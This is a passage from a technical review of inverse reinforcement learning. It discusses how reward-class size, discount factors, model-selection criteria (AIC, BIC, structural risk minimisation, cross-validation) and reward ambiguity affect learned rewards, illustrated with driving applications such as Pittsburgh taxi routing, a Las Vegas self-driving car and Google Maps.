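The claim about the number of policies also depends on a strong restriction. Xu and colleagues consider rewards for which exactly one action in each state has the highest immediate reward. They state that $\Pi_\gamma$ contains one policy at $\gamma = 0$ and, under mild conditions, at least $|S|(|A|-1)^{|S|-1}$ policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. But the count at $\gamma = 0$ is one only if all the allowed rewards agree on which action is immediately best in each state. A full table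 of rewards allows disagreement, so any policy that picks one action in each state can be made optimal at every discount factor by giving a reward of 1 to the actions it picks and 0 to all others. A shorter horizon therefore doesn't reduce the number of possible policies when the rewards are a full table.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Xu and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with rewards at four goal cells and a 15-by-15 grid with rewards at six. They also used two tasks called objectworlds, where the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. The true discount factor was 0.99. They adapted Ng and Russell's linear programming method and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The maximum-entropy method assumes a demonstrator much like the soft-optimal one.

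They counted the states, including those missing from the demonstrations, in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator. This measures imitation in the same environment, with some generalisation to unseen states. With limited data, errors typically fell and then climbed sharply as the assumed discount factor rose. A factor below 0.99 gave the fewest errors in all four tasks and with both methods.

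A learner can find a good discount factor by cross-validation, without knowing the demonstrator's policy in every state. Xu and colleagues learned a reward from 80% of the observations for each of 20 discount factors and kept the factor that best predicted the remaining 20%. Over ten random environments per task, this worked almost as well as choosing the factor by checking every state, and it consistently led to fewer errors than the true factor, 0.99. The reduction in errors is the evidence for a shorter horizon, because they drew all 20 candidates from below 0.99 and the selected factor had to be lower than the true one.

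Two results don't fit a simple overfitting explanation. According to the bound, the best horizon can only lengthen as the data increase. In the experiments, the best discount factor started high when data were scarcest, fell as data were added, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues attribute the high starting value to planning ahead, which lets the learner extend the few observed actions to nearby states. The bound has no term for this benefit. Longer horizons also still caused more errors when data were abundant, although overfitting should then have mattered less.

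A shorter horizon can also distort the learned reward. Suppose a driver is 20 steps from her destination. The reward for arriving keeps 82% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.08% at 0.7. To make arrival count as much at 0.7, the learner must make its reward about 1,000 times larger or add rewards along the way. Either reward could reproduce her route, but an engineer who reused it with a discount factor of 0.99 could get very different behaviour. The experiments scored only the learned actions, so they are not evidence that a shorter horizon brings the learned reward closer to the true one.

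### Gaussian processes and neural networks

Some older experiments varied both the reward class and the number of demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) compared three methods that assume linear rewards with two that don't. The nonlinear methods were the Gaussian-process method of Levine, Popović and Koltun and a deep version that stacks Gaussian processes so that one layer supplies features to the next.

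The comparison used objectworlds and measured how much value the learned policy lost relative to the optimal one under the true reward. It tested imitation in the training world and transfer in new worlds without demonstrations. The deep version did best in both, and its advantage became clearer with more data. Results from the two Gaussian-process methods also varied less between repeated experiments. We would expect the opposite if richer classes always overfitted more.

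A Gaussian process can represent a huge range of rewards, but it favours smooth ones, so it fits a sharp jump in reward only if the data support it strongly enough. The range of rewards a method can represent is thus a poor guide to how easily it overfits. The methods also differed in how they learned from the demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward class.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of a richer reward class by keeping the maximum-entropy objective and replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural network. A network with a single linear output and no hidden layers is equivalent to the older linear method, and their experiments used two hidden layers. To compute the gradient, the learner subtracts the expected number of visits to each state under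 its current reward from the demonstrator's number of visits, and backpropagation turns these differences into changes to the network's weights. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

They tested this method in training and transfer worlds, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It matched the best existing methods on established benchmarks and beat them on a new benchmark where the features interacted in complicated ways. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network caught up as more were added. The network also overfitted slightly more when irrelevant features were present. These results fit the usual expectation that a flexible class needs more data but performs better when the true reward is complicated.

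Neither study tested transfer to different dynamics. The objects are arranged differently in a new objectworld, but movement works as before. A reward that generalises to new maps could still contain shaping terms that produce the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change, as on icy roads.

### Adversarial rewards and smaller alternatives

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) explained precisely how the largest reward class overfits. They proved that if a learner can assign any reward to each state-action pair without penalty, its policy will visit each pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. If the learner has the demonstrator's exact policy, it will imitate the demonstrator perfectly.

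With a finite record, the learner also copies the gaps. The driver's full table had 5,000 state-action pairs, but a two-minute recording with 1,200 observations covers at most 1,200 of them, so at least 3,800 have a recorded frequency of zero. To match the recording exactly, the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs, even if the driver missed most of them by chance.

Restricting the reward class prevents this, because the learner then matches only a few feature totals. But Ho and Ermon point out that linear classes often fail to imitate the demonstrator unless the designer has chosen the features very carefully. They kept a rich class and added a penalty so that small mismatches in frequency matter little. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's while training the learner to make the two indistinguishable. They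 report that it beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks, with various amounts of data, though these experiments again measure imitation.

Methods of this kind became a common choice for large problems, but later work has questioned whether such flexible rewards are necessary. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) extended the F-statistic method to cubic features and compared it on four simulated robots with GAIL and AIRL, a related adversarial method that learns a reward for later use. The adversarial reward networks had 609 parameters each, while the extended method selected sets of 10 to 20 features.

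| Robot | Selected features | Return with selected features | Return with state variables only | AIRL | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 4,923 | 5,264 | 2,186 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,856 | 872 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 1,222 | 1,289 | 628 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | 1,681 | −1,189 | −389 | 1,970 |

The selected features gave the best learned policy on every robot. Baimukashev and colleagues say the features outperformed the adversarial methods because a reward with fewer parameters is easier to learn from limited data. But the adversarial methods also train their rewards differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the size of the reward class. A fairer test would train a 609-parameter reward and a 12-feature reward with the same algorithm and vary the number of demonstrations.

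Baimukashev and colleagues also left the full set of cubic candidates out of the comparison because they considered it impractical with a finite number of demonstrations. The results therefore can't confirm the CartPole finding that a full set can do worse than a selection from it. The selected sets did better than the state variables alone on all four robots, which shows that the state variables alone were too few.

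For HalfCheetah, Baimukashev and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true one. Over 150 trajectories, the correlation was 0.78, so a linear fit would account for about 61% of the variation. This is encouraging because the learner had no access to the true reward. However, a correlation for one reward class can't show whether a larger class would have recovered the reward more accurately.

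### Irrelevant features and preference data

A learned reward may also depend on something that happened to accompany good behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied this problem in rewards learned from preferences, which are judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The experiments added distractor features, which have no effect on the true reward but can correlate with it in the data.

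With distractors present, the policies trained on the learned reward moved much further from the states and actions in the preference data. A distractor's correlation with the true reward may not hold outside that data. A policy that maximises the learned reward can push a distractor far beyond its usual values, where the correlation breaks down and the learned reward gives high scores to behaviour that the true reward would not.

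This result may not carry over to learning from demonstrations. Methods that match feature totals repeatedly compare the learner's current behaviour with the demonstrator's. If the learner collects more of a distractor than the demonstrator did, the next update lowers that distractor's weight. A reward learned from a fixed set of preferences gets no such correction while a policy is being trained on it.

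A reward learned from demonstrations also loses this protection when an engineer reuses it elsewhere. Suppose a driver slows down near schools, and nearly all the streets with schools in her town have street lighting. A learner with features for both may put much of the weight on the lighting. A car using the learned reward would still slow down in roughly the right places in her town, but in a town with lit motorways it would slow down on those too.

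## How far do the bias-variance trade-off and model selection carry over?

The bias-variance trade-off applies to predicting a demonstrator's behaviour almost as well as to ordinary regression. But it leaves out one source of error in the inferred reward, and the standard methods for choosing a model's size can't detect that error because they score a model by its predictions.

### Matching the terms

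Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, consider a learner that uses training data $\mathcal{D}$ to build a function $f(x;\mathcal{D})$ that predicts $y$ from $x$. The best possible prediction is the mean of $y$ given $x$, written $\mathbb{E}[y|x]$. Averaged over training sets, the squared distance between the two splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(f-\mathbb{E}[y|x])^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f]-\mathbb{E}[y|x]\right)^2+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(f-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f])^2\right].$$

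The squared bias is the error of the average prediction, and the variance measures how much the prediction depends on the training set. Wrong models have high bias, and learners with almost no assumptions have high variance and need very large training sets. The randomness of $y$ adds error that no predictor can avoid.

In inverse reinforcement learning, approximation error corresponds to bias and estimation error to variance. The entropy of the demonstrator's own choices is the unavoidable minimum. If the loss on a new decision is its negative log-likelihood, the expected loss is the sum of the three. For the two-lane driver and a maximum-likelihood learner with 1,000 recorded decisions, it comes to:

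| Reward class | Driver's entropy | Approximation error | Estimation error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 ("in B") | 0.5822 | 0.1109 | 0.0014 | 0.6945 |
| Class 2 (adds "switches") | 0.5822 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.5832 |
| Class 3 (adds "stays in A") | 0.5822 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.5832 |

Bias doesn't correspond exactly to approximation error, because bias depends on the learner's average prediction, while approximation error depends only on the best reward in the class. For example, a learner that shrinks all weights towards zero has some bias even when its class contains the true reward.

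Geman and colleagues also point out that, with limited data, a small wrong model can predict better than a flexible one that would converge to the truth with enough data. This happened in the earlier example with 400 choices, where the one-feature class predicted slightly better although it excluded the true reward.

### Likelihood with the wrong model

White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong, but this limit may not be the quantity the analyst wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, the limit is the best-in-class reward.

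White also showed that misspecification invalidates the standard significance tests, which analysts might use to decide whether a feature belongs in the reward. In the earlier example with ten-decision trips and one right-lane feature, the driver's correlated choices make the variance of the estimated weight 2.4 times what the standard formula gives. The best weight is zero, but a test at the 5% level would find a significant preference for or against the right lane about 21% of the time.

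White gives statistics that remain valid under misspecification, along with tests that detect it. In a well-specified model, the curvature of the log-likelihood equals the variance of its gradient. On the driver's trips, the variance is 2.4 times the curvature, so with enough trips an analyst could tell that the class is missing something. Class 3 would pass the test because it is well-specified.

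### The error that has no counterpart in prediction

Suppose a reward class contains the true reward, with weights $w_E$, and a maximum-likelihood learner returns $\hat w$. Its error splits into

$$\hat w-w_E=u+k,$$

where $k$ lies along the unidentifiable directions and $u$ is perpendicular to them. More demonstrations shrink $u$, but they have no effect on $k$, because every possible record of behaviour has the same likelihood whatever $k$ is. The value of $k$ comes from the learner's starting point, its penalty on large weights or its prior.

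Learners that match feature totals can do worse when the dynamics are random. Chance events in the demonstrations, such as a run of green lights, give the loss a slight slope along an unidentifiable direction. The loss has no curvature in that direction, so the weights drift until they reach a penalty or a limit.

The table compares the sources of error:

| Source of error | More demonstrations | A larger nested class | Affects held-out likelihood |
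|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No change | Falls or stays the same | Yes |
| Estimation error | Falls | Usually rises | Yes |
| Ambiguity | No change | Stays the same or grows | No |

Held-out likelihood is the probability a model gives to demonstrations not used for fitting. It exposes overfitting, but in Class 3 the true reward and the fit that fails on the blocked road give the same probability to every choice on the original road, so their held-out scores are equal for any set of demonstrations from that road.

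Regression has a milder version of this problem. If a data set records the same distance in metres and in feet, many pairs of coefficients give the same predictions. This rarely matters for prediction, because the two measurements will have the same ratio in new data. An unidentifiable reward change is more dangerous because its effects cancel only under particular dynamics, and they stopped cancelling when the left lane became blocked.

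The choice between classes can also be ambiguous. Suppose another designer for the two-lane road chooses the features "in B" and "stays in A", but not "switches". This class has two weights, as Class 2 does, and no unidentifiable direction. Both classes can produce any pair of staying probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so they fit every possible record equally well.

For our driver, fitting the new class gives a weight of 2.11 on "in B" and 2.00 on "stays in A". A reader would conclude that she enjoys being in the right lane and staying in the left one, but she only dislikes switching. In the blocked left lane, this reward predicts a 0.881 probability that she chooses "stay", instead of 0.731. No rule based only on fit and the number of weights can choose between this class and Class 2.

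### Structural risk minimisation

In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik contrasts two ways of learning a function. Empirical risk minimisation picks the function with the lowest average loss on the training data. Structural risk minimisation first arranges the functions in nested sets of increasing capacity, then picks the set and the function that minimise an upper bound on the loss on new data.

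In lecture slides, Vapnik (2020) gives the bound as

$$R(f)\le R_{\text{emp}}(f)+\sqrt{e^2+4e\,R_{\text{emp}}(f)},$$

where $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the training loss and $e$ is of order $(h-\ln\eta)/\ell$. Here $\ell$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The capacity $h$ is the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way. Since $e$ grows with $h$ and shrinks with $\ell$, the rule tends to choose a larger set when more data are available. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, accordingly describe the method as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data.

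In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) use structural risk minimization to choose a reward class. Their method requires a training loss for rewards and a measure of each class's capacity.

The loss relies on the fact that, at an optimal policy, the gradient of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. Suppose the number $\theta$ describes how hard a driver steers back for each metre she drifts from the centre of her lane. If her $\theta$ is optimal for a reward, a tiny change in $\theta$ doesn't change her expected return to first order, so a reward with a large gradient is a poor explanation of her driving. Checking the gradient doesn't require finding the best policy for each candidate reward, a step that takes a lot of computation in many other methods.

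For each demonstrated trajectory, Qu and colleagues estimate the gradient with a standard formula called REINFORCE,

$$g_i(r)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r(s_k,a_k).$$

The empirical risk $\hat\epsilon(r)$ is the average of a loss applied to these gradients. In their experiment, the loss is the length of the vector $g_i(r)$. They assume the designer knows the form of the demonstrator's policy and can estimate $\theta$ from the demonstrations.

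To measure capacity, they use the Rademacher complexity. For $M$ trajectories, at a given time step, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i\,r(s^i,a^i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It measures how closely the rewards in a class can match random signs. A class that matches random signs well can also match accidents in the data. Qu and colleagues combine the complexities for all time steps, giving more weight to steps where the policy is sensitive to $\theta$, to obtain a penalty $R(\mathcal{F}_j)$ for each class.

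Their method finds the reward with the lowest empirical risk in each class, then picks the class for which

$$\hat\epsilon(r)+2R(\mathcal{F}_j)$$

is smallest. (At one point they link estimation error to the empirical risk and approximation error to the Rademacher complexity, which reverses the usual terms.)

They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of the chosen reward on new trajectories is at most

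$$\min_r\left[\epsilon(r)+4R(\mathcal{F}_{j(r)})\right]$$

plus a term that shrinks as $\sqrt{\log(C/\delta)/M}$. Here $\epsilon(r)$ is the expected risk, $j(r)$ is the class that contains $r$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The method therefore does nearly as well as if it had known in advance which class gave the best balance of risk and complexity.

The guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories, five classes, and $\delta=0.05$, and the best candidate has three features no larger than 1. If the policy is equally sensitive to $\theta$ throughout, the guarantee allows the chosen reward's risk to exceed that candidate's by about 55% of the largest risk possible for any reward between −1 and 1.

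### Testing the method on linear-quadratic control

Qu and colleagues tested the method on linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the reward is a negative quadratic that penalises large states and actions. They built five nested reward classes, each with one more quadratic penalty than the last. The true reward used three of these penalties. They ran 50 trials with 1,000 demonstrated trajectories.

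The empirical risk fell until class 3 and then barely changed, since class 3 already contained the true reward. The complexity penalty kept growing. Their sum, averaged over the trials, was lowest at class 3, although the method occasionally chose class 1 or 2.

The result shows that the method works when the candidate features are well chosen and the fit clearly stops improving at the right class. But comparing these five classes did not test whether the method can reject a feature that seems useful but is irrelevant to the reward.

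### Shaping features can look like good rewards

A pure shaping feature has this problem. Its expected return is the same under every policy, so the gradient of that return is always zero. The gradient of the true reward's expected return is also zero at an optimal policy.

Qu and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 (the simplex) to exclude the zero reward, which would otherwise pass their check. But this constraint still allows a reward that puts all its weight on a shaping feature.

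Their formula takes the average length of the gradients for individual trajectories, not the length of the average gradient. Because individual trajectories vary, a shaping feature has a positive risk under this formula, but so does the true reward.

For example, suppose a driver makes a single steering correction $a$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\theta=0$ and standard deviation 1. Her true reward is $-a^2$, so zero is the best mean. The gradient estimate for one trajectory is $-a^3$, which averages zero but has an average size of 1.60. Under a constant reward of 1, the gradient estimate is $a$, with an average size of 0.80. The constant reward is pure shaping and makes every correction equally good, but it has half the risk of the true reward, and more data would only confirm this ranking.

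Averaging the gradients before taking their length would reduce the true reward's risk to zero as the data grew, but it would do the same for a constant reward. A designer could instead use the rank test to find and remove shaping features before applying the method.

The simplex also makes the method sensitive to units. If a designer records a feature in kilometres instead of metres, its gradient and penalty both become a thousand times smaller, so the method favours it only because of the change in units. Because the weights must be non-negative, the designer also has to know in advance whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes each feature. Including the negative of each feature would remove this requirement, but a feature and its negative could then cancel and bring back the zero reward.

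### The choice can depend on the bound

For rewards with weights on the simplex, Qu and colleagues bound the complexity at each time step by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{p=1}^q\Phi_p,$$

where $q$ is the number of features and $\Phi_p$ is the largest size of feature $p$ in the data. With features of similar size, this penalty grows in proportion to $q$.

A much tighter bound is available. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so the reward in the class that best matches a set of random signs always puts all its weight on one feature. The complexity then depends only on the best match among $q$ individual features. If each feature is a single number, a standard result called Massart's lemma bounds it by

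$$\Phi_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\log q}{M}},$$

where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the largest of the $\Phi_p$. With one feature the bound is zero. This is correct, because the weight must be 1 and the class contains only one reward.

The choice of bound can change which class is selected. Suppose there are 1,000 one-step trajectories, all features have size 1, and the other factors in the penalty equal 1. A class with three features has an empirical risk of 0.40, and a class with five has 0.32.

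| Features | Empirical risk | Total with the sum bound | Total with the logarithmic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.590 | 0.494 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.636 | 0.433 |

The sum bound favours three features and the logarithmic bound favours five, but both are valid upper bounds, so the method's guarantee holds with either. Constant factors also matter. For linear rewards, Qu and colleagues multiply the penalty by $1/(2L)$, whereas their general rule implies $2L$, where $L$ measures how fast the loss can change with the gradient. In their experiment $L$ equals 1, so the penalty is a quarter of what the general rule requires.

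Their experiment is not sensitive to these details, because the empirical risk hardly fell after class 3 and even a small penalty would have favoured stopping there. When each added feature improves the fit a little, as often happens with real demonstrators, the details could change which class is selected.

### AIC and BIC

Two simpler criteria penalise the number of weights directly. *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) uses both to compare models of people's choices. If a model has $p$ weights, a maximised likelihood of $\hat L$ and $o$ observations, then

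$$\text{AIC}=2p-2\log\hat L,\qquad \text{BIC}=p\log o-2\log\hat L,$$

and the model with the lower value wins.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each weight more than AIC does once there are at least eight observations. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that BIC is consistent, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as data accumulate.

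AIC and BIC can still favour a class with a misleading reward. In the earlier example of 400 choices in two situations, the true feature weights are 0 and 1. The class with only the first feature predicts well, but it gives that feature a weight of about 0.90 instead of 0. By the usual large-sample approximation, AIC would select the correct two-feature class in only 32% of samples, and BIC in 6%. Selecting it half the time would take about 970 choices with AIC and about 4,000 with BIC.

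When the second feature is irrelevant, AIC wrongly includes it in about 16% of samples, however large they are. BIC's rate of this error falls to zero as the sample size grows.

AIC and BIC sometimes agree. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared models of people choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs, and both criteria supported the same conclusions. The criteria disagreed in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), which allowed non-zero rewards in all 81 states of a task. For most groups of participants, AIC favoured a model that combined the value of each action with an additional term. BIC favoured a model with far fewer parameters, which used only the additional term.

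### Counting identifiable directions

If a reward class has unidentifiable directions, $p$ in AIC should be the number of identifiable directions, not the number of weights. Fitting one identifiable weight to noise raises the log-likelihood of the training data by about one half on average, and lowers that of new data by about the same amount. AIC corrects for this gap. Moving along an unidentifiable direction changes neither likelihood, so it adds nothing to the gap.

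The designer can find the right number of parameters to count by computing the rank of the Hessian. For the driver's full table, the rank is 4,000, although the table has 5,000 weights. With 10,000 recorded decisions, counting all the weights would make the table's penalty too large by 2,000 points under AIC and about 9,200 under BIC.

AIC can also favor a smaller class only because it counts weights that the data cannot identify. Suppose a designer adds four features, three of which only add ambiguity, and the log-likelihood rises by 3. AIC rises by 2 if we count all four weights, which favors the smaller class, but falls by 4 if we count only the one identifiable direction, which favors the larger class.

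The penalty for overfitting is unsuited to handling reward ambiguity, so the designer should check separately which ambiguities would matter for transfer. Counting every weight appears to help on the two-lane road, where it favours Class 2 over Class 3 although both have two identifiable directions. But it would penalise the harmless constant hidden in Abbeel and Ng's lane features just as much.

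If the class is misspecified, the parameter count needs another correction. Replacing it with the effective dimension gives Takeuchi's information criterion. On the driver's ten-decision trips, the penalty for the class with one weight should use an effective dimension of 2.4.

### Cross-validation and Bayesian evidence

Cross-validation avoids counting. The analyst fits each class to some of the demonstrations, measures its likelihood on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. Each trajectory should be kept whole, because the decisions within it may be correlated. Xu and colleagues used a single split of this kind to choose a discount factor.

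The method works even when the learner uses penalties that make the number of weights meaningless. But it can't distinguish two classes that produce the same policies, as Class 2 and Class 3 do. Holding out a different environment instead of more trips on the same road would reveal the difference. On the blocked road, the misleading fit at $t=-0.2$ loses 0.374 nats per decision in the left lane.

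A Bayesian analyst compares classes by their evidence, the average probability that a class gives to the demonstrations before seeing them,

$$p(\mathcal{D}|\mathcal{F}_j)=\int p(\mathcal{D}|w)\,p(w|\mathcal{F}_j)\,dw.$$

A large class spreads its prior over many kinds of behaviour, so it gives less probability to the behaviour that occurs. With $o$ observations and $q$ identifiable directions, the logarithm of the evidence is roughly $\log\hat L-\tfrac q2\log o$, plus a term that stays bounded as $o$ grows. Multiplying this by −2 gives BIC with the correct parameter count, $q$. An unidentifiable direction adds nothing to the $\log o$ penalty because the likelihood is constant along it.

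Evidence can therefore select a reward class without identifying the reward within it. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that one of the main differences between methods is the preference they use to pick a single reward. It describes a Bayesian method that returns the posterior mean reward. Along an unidentifiable direction, this mean reflects only the prior, however many demonstrations the learner receives.

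Model selection is more informative when the choice of model affects behaviour. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies demonstrations that come from several reward functions, without labels showing which reward produced each one. With 16 demonstrations of each reward, methods that inferred the number of rewards from the data were less sensitive to changes in the true number than versions that always assumed two or five. Assuming too few or too many made imitation worse.

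### Double descent

The classical trade-off suggests that error on new data falls and then rises as a model grows. In many neural networks and linear models, it can then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Error often peaks near the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly, and declines as the model grows further.

Beyond the peak, many choices of weights fit the data exactly. Training often ends at one with small weights, and the resulting predictions can vary less between training sets than those of a model barely large enough to fit the data exactly. The fitting method thus limits the variance that the size of the class would otherwise allow.

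A very large reward class might therefore predict behaviour well, but fitting the demonstrations exactly is risky when the demonstrator is soft-optimal. Suppose the data contain only one decision in some state, where the driver brakes. Without a penalty on large rewards, fitting the full reward table pushes the predicted probability of braking there towards 1. If the driver coasts the next time, the held-out loss can be arbitrarily large. A large class needs a penalty or early stopping to avoid this.

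Good prediction would still leave the reward ambiguous. In a linear class, the gradient of the log-likelihood has no component along an unidentifiable direction. Gradient descent therefore never moves the weights in that direction, and they keep whatever component they had at the start. For Class 3, with the driver's exact policy as data, three starting points lead to three different rewards:

| Starting weights | Predicted probability of "stay" on the original road | In the blocked left lane |
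|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0.731 | 0.638 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.731 | 0.838 |

The correct probability in the blocked lane is 0.731. The full table is a larger class, with a free reward for each of the four state-action pairs. Gradient descent on this class, starting from zero, ends with a reward of 0.5 for staying and −0.5 for switching in both lanes. This is the true reward plus a constant, so it predicts 0.731 in the blocked lane as well.

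Transfer error is large in Class 1, zero in Class 2, positive in Class 3 and zero again in the full table, so a plot of it against class size would look like double descent. But the full table succeeds only because this driver's true reward happens to be symmetrical between the lanes. It would fail for the driver with true weights of (−3.8, −2.8, −3.6), who behaves identically on the original road and so produces the same table of rewards.

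Neural networks are harder to analyse because the same weights affect the reward in many states. A training step that improves the fit can also move the reward in an unidentifiable direction, so the learned reward may depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the length of training.

Geman and colleagues warned in 1992 that flexible methods give "essentially unpredictable results" when they extrapolate, and concluded that designers must build suitable biases into the learner. Predicting behaviour under new dynamics is extrapolation. Leaving "stays in A" out of Class 3 would be such a bias, and it would help only if the driver doesn't care about staying in the left lane.

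## How do practitioners choose the number of features?

Practitioners mostly choose features from what they know about the task, limit the number to what their data and computers can handle, and check the result on held-out demonstrations. Three well-documented driving applications ended up with 22, about 88,700 and 360 million reward parameters. Their checks measured how well the learned reward predicted or guided driving, but not whether a different reward would do equally well.

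### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers from 12 weeks of GPS records. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, and tested on the other 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments, far too many to give each its own reward.

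Instead, they sorted the segments by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the transitions between segments into straight, left, right, hard left and hard right. A route's 22 features are the miles it covers in each segment category and the number of transitions of each kind. On the test trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, and the fastest route did so on 43.1%.

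These experiments compared learning methods, not feature sets, but a rough calculation suggests that the data could have supported many more features. In a well-specified class, the earlier formula $d/(2n)$ gives an estimation error of about 0.006 nats per trip for 22 weights and 1,850 trips, and 0.054 for 200 weights. Both are small compared with the difference of about 1.06 in average log-probability between the two probabilistic models in the comparison, so overfitting was unlikely.

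*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, added features for time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. The shared distance rose to 82.6%, and the proportion of 90% matches to 61.0%. The fastest-route baseline barely changed (72.5% and 44.0%), so the new features probably produced much of the gain, although the two tests weren't identical.

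The follow-up also compared the reward with models that predict the next turn directly from the current road and the destination, which they place on a grid. Refining the grid from one cell to 900 added many parameters, but the proportion of 90% matches fell from 30.1% to 29.4%. A finer grid splits the trips into smaller groups, whereas every trip can be used to estimate the same reward weights, wherever it ends.

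Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of exact weights ill-posed and offer maximum entropy as a principled way to deal with the ambiguity. Maximum entropy picks out a single distribution over routes, but different sets of weights can produce that distribution. Every mile of a route has one road type, one speed category and one lane category, so the miles in each of these three groups add up to the route's length. Adding ten seconds per mile to every road type and subtracting ten from every speed category leaves every route's cost unchanged. The 22 weights therefore describe at most 20 independent features, and only the differences in cost between road types are meaningful.

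The turn costs have a subtler problem. On a regular street grid, two routes that leave in the same direction and arrive in the same direction have the same number of left turns minus right turns, unless one route turns through an extra 360 degrees. Raising the cost of left turns and lowering the cost of right turns by the same amount therefore changes the total cost of most competing routes equally. Drivers reveal a particular dislike of left turns only when they choose between routes that differ by a full turn, for example by making three right turns instead of one left. Real streets are less regular, which reduces the problem, and the rank test would measure by how much.

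### A self-driving car in Las Vegas

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) combined hand-designed features with a neural network. Their planner generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories for the next few seconds, discards those that fail a safety check, and uses the network to score the rest. They trained the network's approximately 88,700 parameters on about 109,000 scenes of human driving, each 11 seconds long.

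The network receives six groups of features:

- time to collision
- distance and speed relative to the vehicle ahead
- maximum jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes
- maximum sideways acceleration
- how smoothly the trajectory continues the last second of driving
- compliance with the speed limit

To check whether each group was needed, Phan-Minh and colleagues removed one at a time and tested the resulting planner on 1,000 recorded scenes. Without time to collision, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.055. Without the continuity feature, the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.697. Removing jerk brought the car slightly closer to the human driver's path but lowered the safety score from 0.925 to 0.863. They concluded that all six groups matter. This kind of test can show that a feature set is too large, but not whether a seventh group would help.

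They also varied how freely the groups could interact. A network that scored each group separately and added the scores reached a safety score of 0.900, while one that merged all the inputs at the start reached 0.816. The best design, at 0.925, processed each group separately before letting it interact with the others. The merged network had the fewest built-in restrictions, so it probably did worse because it overfit or was harder to optimize, not because it was unable to represent a suitable reward.

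The final score is a weighted sum of six numbers, one per group, as in a traditional linear reward. The six weights can't be interpreted as preferences, though, because a network computes each number from the other groups as well as its own.

The score also mixes what a driver likes about the next few seconds with what those seconds make possible later. Early braking may score well partly because of how long a car takes to stop on dry asphalt, so the same scores could be wrong on ice. The road test took place on the Las Vegas Strip, and Phan-Minh and colleagues had collected the demonstrations in the same city. With the safety filter on, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the human operator took over only where the rules required it. This is good evidence that the car can imitate drivers, with some help from the filter, but it doesn't test whether the scores transfer to different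 conditions.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a far larger system, which learns from the trips of people using navigation. Google's researchers compared a linear reward with 3,900 weights, a neural network with 144,000 weights, and a class with a separate reward for each of the 360 million turns in the road network. They also tried adding the neural network's reward to the turn rewards.

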